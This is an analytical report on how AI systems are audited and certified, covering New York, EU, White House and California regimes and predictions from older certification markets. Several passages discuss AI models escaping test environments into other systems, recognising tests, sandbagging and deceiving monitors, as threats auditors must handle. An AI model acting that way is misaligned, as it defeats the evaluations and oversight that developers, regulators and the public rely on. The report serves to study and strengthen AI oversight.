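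The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than follow up on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of the software. It declined to investigate why so few people complained, look for violations without a complaint, or fully pursue the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

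The department has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, says it has more money and staff under Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission. But no fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public. The department's promises concern how it handles the complaints and audits it receives, so they will have little effect on employers who have decided the law does not cover them.

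### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem of not knowing who needs an audit. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission publicly names each one, so anyone can see when a named company hasn't published an audit.

Each of these companies must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers all the company's duties under the act, including those that apply to the systems that recommend and remove posts. Most of the first reports appeared in late 2024, largely from big accounting and consulting firms. The law gives auditors a right of access to the company's data and premises, a right that New York's auditors lack.

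The rules on independence are also stricter. An auditor may not sell the company other services connected with the audit in the 12 months before or after it. The auditor also may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or charge a fee that depends on the result. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, so it can look for a lenient one.

The criteria are the weak point of these audits. The act requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" and "diligent" manner and to reduce risks with "proportionate" measures. The Commission's detailed audit rules set no numerical thresholds for these terms. They require each platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and auditors in the first round commonly tested platforms against those benchmarks.

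Suppose one platform defines "timely" as within 24 hours and meets that target for 94% of reports, while another defines it as within seven days and meets that target for 99%. The second platform gets the better audit result despite its slower service. An accountant preparing an ordinary attestation should decline the job if the criteria are unsuitable, but here the law requires an audit whether or not good criteria exist. The auditors partly addressed this problem by disclosing the benchmarks, which lets a careful reader compare platforms, but few users will read several hundred pages of audit reports.

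Auditors rate each duty "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative makes the overall opinion negative. The overall opinion is therefore a poor guide to how well a platform behaves. A platform with 40 duties and an independent 95% chance of passing each would avoid a negative opinion only 13% of the time. The conclusions on individual duties are more informative, but some auditors gave none on the duties in most doubt, those the Commission was already investigating.

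The Commission can investigate without waiting for auditors, so it can still find a violation when an audit is too generous. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against the social network X, after its own investigation. The enforcers in New York, by contrast, had largely waited for complaints.

### The AI Act: duties postponed for lack of standards

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, mark exams or assess creditworthiness, to manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The act leaves the technical detail to European standards, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not create that presumption.

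In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first major draft, on quality management, did not go out for public comment until October 2025, less than a year before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on new dates.

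| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

New York made audits compulsory before it had settled how to do them, while the EU delayed its duties to allow time to finish the criteria. The delay prevents a rush of certificates issued against unfinished standards, but it also frees providers of hiring software from the duties for another 16 months. The standards may still not be ready by the new dates, so in 2027 the EU could again have to choose between delaying the duties and applying them without finished standards.

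Even when the duties apply, most providers will not need an outside auditor. A company that sells hiring software in the EU will assess its own compliance and sign a declaration. Among the listed purposes, the main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition. If no agreed technical standards exist, providers of these systems must use an outside body, which would have to assess them without such standards.

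### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In the United States, the most capable AI models come under a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Later lists of signatories name SpaceX, which xAI is part of, instead of xAI. Trump called the one-page text "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

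The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed followed reports that several companies' models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates for these layers that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on 3 December.

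| Layer | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent unintended hacking | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
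| Independent board committee | Receive the teams' and auditors' reports and oversee repairs | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due, so an auditor that signs a contract in December may not know which standards it will apply. Each company writes its own standards, so the six audits could each use different criteria, as the first platform audits in Europe did. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, but there is no deadline for producing them.

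The accord does not define a qualified or independent auditor, or set rules for conflicts of interest. Desai warns that two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the assessors' work. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from such rules, since new competitors would have to meet them too. But her description of the gap is accurate, and TRUSTe and the early ESG raters are examples of the problems that can arise when nobody defines what assessors must do.

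As of 6 December, no company appears to have named an auditor hired under the accord. Because the accord's wording is "auditor or evaluator", a company could satisfy it with either an accounting firm or a technical research group. An accounting firm knows how to test whether staff follow a procedure, while a research group is more likely to notice that a model has learned to behave differently when observed.

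The companies face no legal penalty for missing the dates (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*), and the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Fear of public embarrassment could still push six well-known companies to keep at least their promise to hire someone, which outsiders can easily check. It will have less effect on the quality of the audit, because the published commitments do not require anyone to release the results.

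Companies have already tried to limit what outside evaluators publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation into their negotiations with evaluators. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators before publication, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But a clause that allows cuts for this reason can also be used to remove embarrassing findings, and readers of the published report cannot tell why a passage was cut.

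The accord mentions possible future laws, and Congress has drafts to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. Any of them would let the government check the models without relying on an auditor the company had chosen.

### What an outside review of a developer could settle

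Suppose an AI developer publishes a report concluding that its models pose a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims the developer did not intend. An independent research group, the kind of evaluator the accord allows, then reviews the report.

METR's best guess was that the model was low-risk, as Anthropic claimed, mainly because it was not capable of causing a catastrophe. A model could also be low-risk because safeguards would stop it or because training has given it acceptable aims. Limited capability is the least durable of these reasons, since each new generation is more capable.

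METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Weak methods make a reassuring report less informative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is low, and that a company would always publish a reassuring report when the risk is low. If the company's methods are so weak that it would also publish one 80% of the time when the risk is high, then by Bayes' rule the report raises the reader's confidence only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 92%. If better methods reduced that 80% to 20%, the reader's confidence would rise to 98%.

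METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. They led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is strong evidence for letting auditors see more than the public does, although readers cannot check METR's conclusion against the withheld examples.

METR's policy has been to refuse payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. It depends mainly on donations. It therefore loses no fees by giving a critical review, unlike an accounting firm that gives a client a bad SOC 2 report. But METR could still lose access, because each developer decides what to show outsiders and could show less next time.

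Without an agreed standard for how much evidence is enough to show that a model is safe, any reviewer's verdict would rest on expert judgement, and another group might find the same documents more or less convincing. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A review that takes several months may therefore describe models that the developer has already replaced.

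## What the earlier markets predict for AI assurance

Six American AI companies have promised to hire auditors, who will start work without a common standard, much as the first organic certifiers and ESG raters did. Several groups have looked to older industries for lessons. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government advisory body CDEI, names cybersecurity, healthcare and the ESG community as models for building a network of people who keep certification reliable. ESG is an odd choice, because the field grew to more than 140 rating agencies that had not agreed on what to measure.

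The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) examines how AI assurance could become a profession. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, the institute concluded that market incentives could professionalise it without formal regulation only if organisations created shared definitions and practices. Sellers in the older markets rarely created these while competing with one another. SOC 2 had shared criteria from its first report because an established profession had already written them.

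*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison, covering food safety, consumer products, aviation, penetration testing and financial auditing. It proposes a system of audits for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Some of the 48 authors work for organisations that carry out or sell assessments, including METR, UL Solutions and AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1.

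### Six predictions

Each prediction in the table is an inference from the older markets. No one has tested these predictions yet because AI certificates are too new and have too few holders.

| Prediction | Earlier evidence | What to watch for | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| When two assessors independently score the same companies' risk management, their scores will correlate below 0.7 | Strong | Separate grades from each reviewer, or two audits of the same companies | By 2029 |
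| Vendors whose certificate requires no testing of the product will have at least as many incidents as similar vendors without one | Moderate | Incident records compared with lists of certified companies | By 2031 |
| At least one AI auditor will turn out to have given many clients near-identical reports | Strong on the incentive, weak on how often | Leaked or published reports; audits sold with a turnaround of days | By 2029 |
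| When a certified AI product first fails in a well-publicised way, the cause will lie outside the certificate's scope | Moderate | The scope document, dated before the failure | By 2028 |
| Fewer than one in ten business buyers that demand an AI certificate will open the document that states its scope | Weak | Vendors' download records | Testable now |
| No US state or national government will stop frontier AI developers choosing their own auditors until an audit has failed in public | Moderate | New laws, and the events just before them | Into the early 2030s, with new rules about two years after the failure |

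The prediction that assessors will disagree has the most evidence behind it. Assessors disagree because they look at different subjects, collect different evidence about the same subject, and set their own thresholds for "adequate". ESG ratings correlated at only 0.54, and estimates for the same forest projects agreed even less. The prediction should not hold for narrow technical tests, because two laboratories that run the same attacks on the same version of an AI agent should get similar results. However, Brundage and colleagues warn that small differences in setup, or even in the timing of requests, can change those results.

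There are too few frontier developers to measure how closely assessors agree. If two assessors' scores for nine companies correlated at 0.54, the true correlation could plausibly be between −0.2 and 0.9. With 100 companies, the range would narrow to between 0.38 and 0.67. The first good measurement will therefore probably come from the larger market in certificates for AI vendors.

The second prediction is that, because of adverse selection, vendors certified without any testing of their product will have more incidents than similar uncertified vendors. It covers only certificates without testing because TRUSTe certified more than its share of untrustworthy sites, while BBBOnLine, which checked its applicants more closely, apparently did not. Suppose 350 vendors hold such a certificate, and 2.5% of similar vendors without one have an incident. About 9 incidents among the 350 would be normal,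 and TRUSTe's rate of 5.4% would produce about 19, which is enough to notice. If incidents were ten times rarer, the comparison would be between about one incident and two, which is too small a difference to detect.

Auditors face pressure to be fast and lenient because clients can take their business elsewhere. The randomised experiment in Gujarat is good evidence that this freedom leads to false reports, but nobody has measured how common false reports are in SOC 2 or AI audits. The White House accord adds to the time pressure by requiring all six companies to hire an auditor by 31 December. Copied reports come to light only when someone can compare many of them, so three years without a discovery would be weak evidence against the prediction.

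Buyers read a narrow certificate as general approval because the label is short and its limits are in a longer document. The vendor usually chooses the scope and has reason to leave out whatever is most likely to fail, so failures should fall outside the scope more often than by chance. The Windows 2000 certificate excluded the kind of attack the Blaster worm used. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar "expectations gap" in financial auditing. The public believes an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance. These examples are consistent, but researchers chose them because something went wrong, and nobody has counted the failures that certificates did cover.

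The prediction that business buyers will accept badges without reading the documents behind them has the weakest evidence of the six, since that evidence comes mainly from DeepDelver. It is also the easiest to test. Many vendors share their certificates through a web page that records downloads, so a vendor with 200 customers could count how many downloaded the scope document before signing.

Reform tends to follow scandal because a disaster makes a scattered problem visible to everyone at once. The United States began requiring approval of drugs before sale after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Boeing itself had certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts, according to Brundage and colleagues, before two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congress limited such self-certification in 2020.

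There are exceptions. American airlines and aircraft makers asked for federal certification in the 1920s because they thought the public would not fly without it, and Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors after an experiment, without a scandal forcing it to. AI developers could ask for certification too if their customers became frightened enough.

### Where the comparison is weak

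AI differs from the older markets in several ways that could make these predictions too gloomy. Some dangerous abilities of the most capable models can be tested directly. If a model writes a working attack on a piece of software during a test, it has that ability, whatever its developer has written about it. ESG raters never had such a clear result. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because a more skilled tester might have succeeded.

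Frontier developers are also few and well known, so the kind of adverse selection that Edelman found among half a million websites is unlikely. A regulator could examine them all each year, and journalists would notice if one refused. But a small market makes auditors more dependent on each client. Audit rules in other fields often treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. If an auditor's only clients were the six companies in the accord and all paid the same, each would supply about 17% of its fees. To keep every client below 10%, the auditor would need at least 11 clients, more than the nine developers that the AI Safety Index grades.

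Governments got involved in AI assurance much earlier than they did with privacy seals or ESG ratings. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues report that the British institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Government evaluators have no fee to lose by failing a product, but they don't solve every problem. The Orange Book's evaluators worked for the government and still took years to examine products that few people bought.

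Frequent model changes have mixed effects. A developer that replaces its model every four months and waits three months for each audit has a finished audit of its newest model only 25% of the time. But a bad standard for testing models may do less lasting damage than a bad standard for organic farming, because testers have to revise their methods for each generation anyway.

Other differences point to a worse outcome than in the older markets. The most feared harms from frontier models are severe and rare, so they provide very little feedback. If nine developers operated for five years without a catastrophe, that record would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 6% per company. To show by experience alone that the chance was below one in 1,000, the nine companies would have to operate for more than 300 years without a catastrophe. Fire insurers could learn from thousands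 of small fires, and investors can count bond defaults. AI assessors would have to learn from near misses, as aviation does, and developers would have to report them.

Assessors of frontier models also depend on the developer for access. Edelman could test websites without asking TRUSTe or its members, and anyone with a satellite image can check whether a forest is standing. An outsider cannot test a model that a company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators get no more access than ordinary users, and that those with more access usually work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case.

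A water pipe behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected, but a capable AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. It may also perform badly on purpose to avoid triggering a safety limit, which researchers call sandbagging. The closest precedent is the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and cut pollution until it was over. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a model could learn the behaviour without its developer knowing.

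This kind of deception weakens the usual remedy of repeating a test. If five assessors each have an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, the chance that all five miss it is 0.03%. But if there is also a 10% chance that the model recognises tests and hides the ability from everyone, the chance that all five miss it is about 10%, however good they are. Auditors who can examine the model's internal workings are less exposed to this problem than those who can only question it, so the quality of access matters more for AI than it did for any of the older products.

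### Starting before the standards are ready

Auditors cannot learn the work without doing some of it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, assurance firms in Britain told the government that they struggle to find qualified staff. The US Defense Department's CMMC scheme has only around 100 assessors for about 77,000 companies, which shows the shortage that can result when auditors start learning the work too late.

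Starting early can also help assessors learn what to measure, but only if someone records what happens after the assessments are sold and has a reason to act on it. American fire insurers lost money when a building burned down, and they had a wiring code within three years of their laboratory's first test. ESG raters had no comparable feedback, and they still disagree about simple facts after four decades.

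Early assessments can also inform regulators. Brundage and colleagues argue that early norms about access and disclosure will influence what later laws can realistically demand. When the US Department of Agriculture published its unpopular draft, organic growers and shoppers had two decades of experience with private labels and could tell the department what was wrong with the draft. But regulators can also treat an early market as a reason to wait, as the Federal Trade Commission did with privacy seals.

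Experience in the earlier markets suggests that early assessment is worth having, but an early badge is harder to justify. Penetration testing is a useful model because the tester's report lists weaknesses, ranks them by severity and recommends fixes, but gives no overall pass. A company can learn a lot from such a report but has little to show customers, so a careless company has less reason to buy one for appearances. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report similarly gave a judgement with its reservations attached. Assessors could wait to award a pass until different teams had reached the same result on the same system.

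The main objection is that companies pay for badges but may not pay for criticism. Government and philanthropic money could pay for assessments of a dozen frontier developers, but hardly for thousands of AI agent vendors. Those vendors may be assessed only if the assessment comes with a badge.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much an audit could have found. This addresses the problem of buyers mistaking a narrow examination for general approval. The costs in the table are their loose estimates from January 2026, and they assumed heavy investment would start soon after when they estimated dates for the higher levels.

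| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, through its programming interface, and a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the internal workings of key systems, decision records, past incidents and staff | Undisclosed training runs; problems in areas the auditors did not sample | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
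| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and internal messages about safety | Deception that disables the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus hardware and records that show any tampering | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and can switch off the filters that normally block harmful answers. They take most of the company's claims on trust. They might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report among the first audits at this level.

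At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff to see whether practice matches policy, look for sandbagging, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could discover that a company had published only its flattering results, but they still assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

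AAL-3 drops most of that assumption. Auditors have access to every part of the company, follow major decisions as they happen and account for the company's computing power, so a large undisclosed training run would show up as missing capacity. AAL-4 is for situations where the parties don't trust each other, such as an agreement between the United States and China to limit certain kinds of AI. Several independent teams would make surprise inspections, destructively test samples of hardware and offer rewards to whistleblowers.

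Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They also want every conclusion to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and to lapse when any of them changes. That would address the problem with the Windows 2000 certificate, which stayed in force while the product changed.

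The Common Criteria also had numbered levels, and few people checked what "EAL4" meant. The AI levels are better in one respect, because their scope grows with the scrutiny, so an AAL-2 audit must look beyond one system to the company's wider practices. Buyers may still treat "AAL-1" as a pass, particularly because it will be the most common level and the label doesn't show that the assurance is limited.

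The proposal also leaves the payment problem in place at its first two levels, which are the ones developers can buy now or soon. Audited companies can pay for their own audits until AAL-3, when someone else must pay. The first two levels rely instead on disclosure of conflicts, waiting periods for staff who move between auditor and client, and limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client.

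### Assigned auditors and pooled fees

Auditor shopping would end if developers paid into a common fund and an independent body assigned the auditors, as in Gujarat. This would cost little by the industry's standards. An AAL-2 audit for each of nine developers, at $1 million each, would cost $9 million a year. Having a different team repeat two of the audits as back-checks would bring the total to $11 million. Brundage and colleagues suggest repeating audits to inspect auditors, though they do not link this to a payment system.

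They list several possible sources of money, including insurers, an industry levy, a regulator-run fund and business customers in high-risk sectors. They don't recommend one, because evidence on the alternatives is thin, but they wanted progress towards a replacement by the end of 2026. Weeks before that deadline, the accord's published commitments let each company choose its auditor.

As with SOC 2, back-checks work better for measurements than for judgements. Two AI auditors could honestly disagree about a company's safety culture, so pooled fees would work best for the parts of an audit that use repeatable tests. Pooled fees also would not guarantee access, so an assigned auditor would need a legal right to see systems and records, like the one European platform auditors have.

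### A board to inspect the auditors

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning about $27 million from the company for consulting and $25 million for the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron collapsed. The non-profit would set standards for audits, examine samples of auditors' work, fine poor performers and withdraw their credentials. Governments would approve its standards, and people from outside both the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of its board seats.

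This addresses lapses that customers cannot see. An inspector with the power to request TRUSTe's annual review records could have found the missing reviews years before the FTC brought its case. The board would also give AI agent certificates an overseer separate from their seller, which AIUC-1 lacks.

The PCAOB's record suggests that inspection exposes weak work but does not end it, since its inspections have repeatedly found poor attention to detail and box-ticking. A board for AI would also be limited by the lack of agreed criteria for a good AI audit. Until those exist, it could check whether auditors had done the tests they described, but not whether those were the right tests.

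### Licensed verification bodies

Several American states are considering a different kind of overseer, which licenses private bodies to assess AI companies. The advocacy group Fathom promotes this model and describes it in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Under this model, government decides what outcomes AI systems should achieve, and competing independent verification organisations (IVOs) check whether they do. Companies that volunteer receive a trusted signal and clearer legal treatment. Fathom earlier called the result a "gold standard" seal.

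California was the first state to enact such a framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law, a state agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028, and procedures for suspending those that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. The agency must also state that its criteria do not endorse any AI system. No company has to hire an IVO.

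AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. California must set up a register by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered people may not audit compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). CalMatters reports that registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it.

Together the two laws address unqualified and conflicted auditors, which nobody did for privacy seals, but they do much less to stop developers from shopping for a lenient assessor. Developers may pay IVOs at market rates as long as the fee does not depend on the result, and a developer that dislikes one IVO can choose another. SOC 2 accountants already work under similar rules. The competition among IVOs that Fathom sees as a strength could favor the most lenient ones.

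An early version of SB 813 would have made this worse. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). That protection would have made a certificate valuable to developers even if every customer ignored it, and a certificate that was easy to get would have protected them as well as a strict one. In the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case.

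The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both laws, arguing that national and international standards were still developing. This repeats the lock-in argument, which is weaker against these laws than against a fixed test because SB 813 directs the agency to keep revising its criteria and to align them with existing standards where practical. The greater risk is delay. The accord's auditors are due two years before the register, and StateScoop reports that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers. If those audits begin before 2028, companies will be choosing auditors before California has decided what qualifies an auditor.

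Connecticut has passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme, according to Fathom. A bill in the Virginia General Assembly (2026) would have licensed IVOs, but the enacted version only ordered a study, according to the policy-tracking service PRIA. Minnesota legislators introduced a licensing bill in March, according to LegiPlex's *Minnesota House Bill HF4544* (2026). In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft from June would have CAISI license IVOs to monitor frontier models for catastrophic risk and report serious failures to the Attorney General, according to Fathom. That duty would make an IVO more like an inspector than a seller of certification seals, although the draft's effect would depend on who chose and paid the IVO.

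### Insurance

Insurers address two failures, because they lose money when a careless certificate leads to a claim and they keep records of what went wrong. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies while others sell special cover for it. Their paper recommends that governments rule quickly on requests for such exclusions and require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit AI cover. Once it is clear who bears the risk, businesses would have a financial reason to prefer audited models.

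They expect this to work mainly for everyday losses from using AI, and much less for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Suppose, for example, that a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and the developer's policy pays out at most $100 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year, so a $1 million audit is worthwhile for society if it removes more than a tenth of the risk. But the insurer's expected loss is only $100,000 a year, so it would not pay for the audit even if it removed all the risk. For an AI agent that might issue a few thousand wrong refunds, the policy could cover the whole loss, so the insurer would have the same interest as the customer in an honest test.
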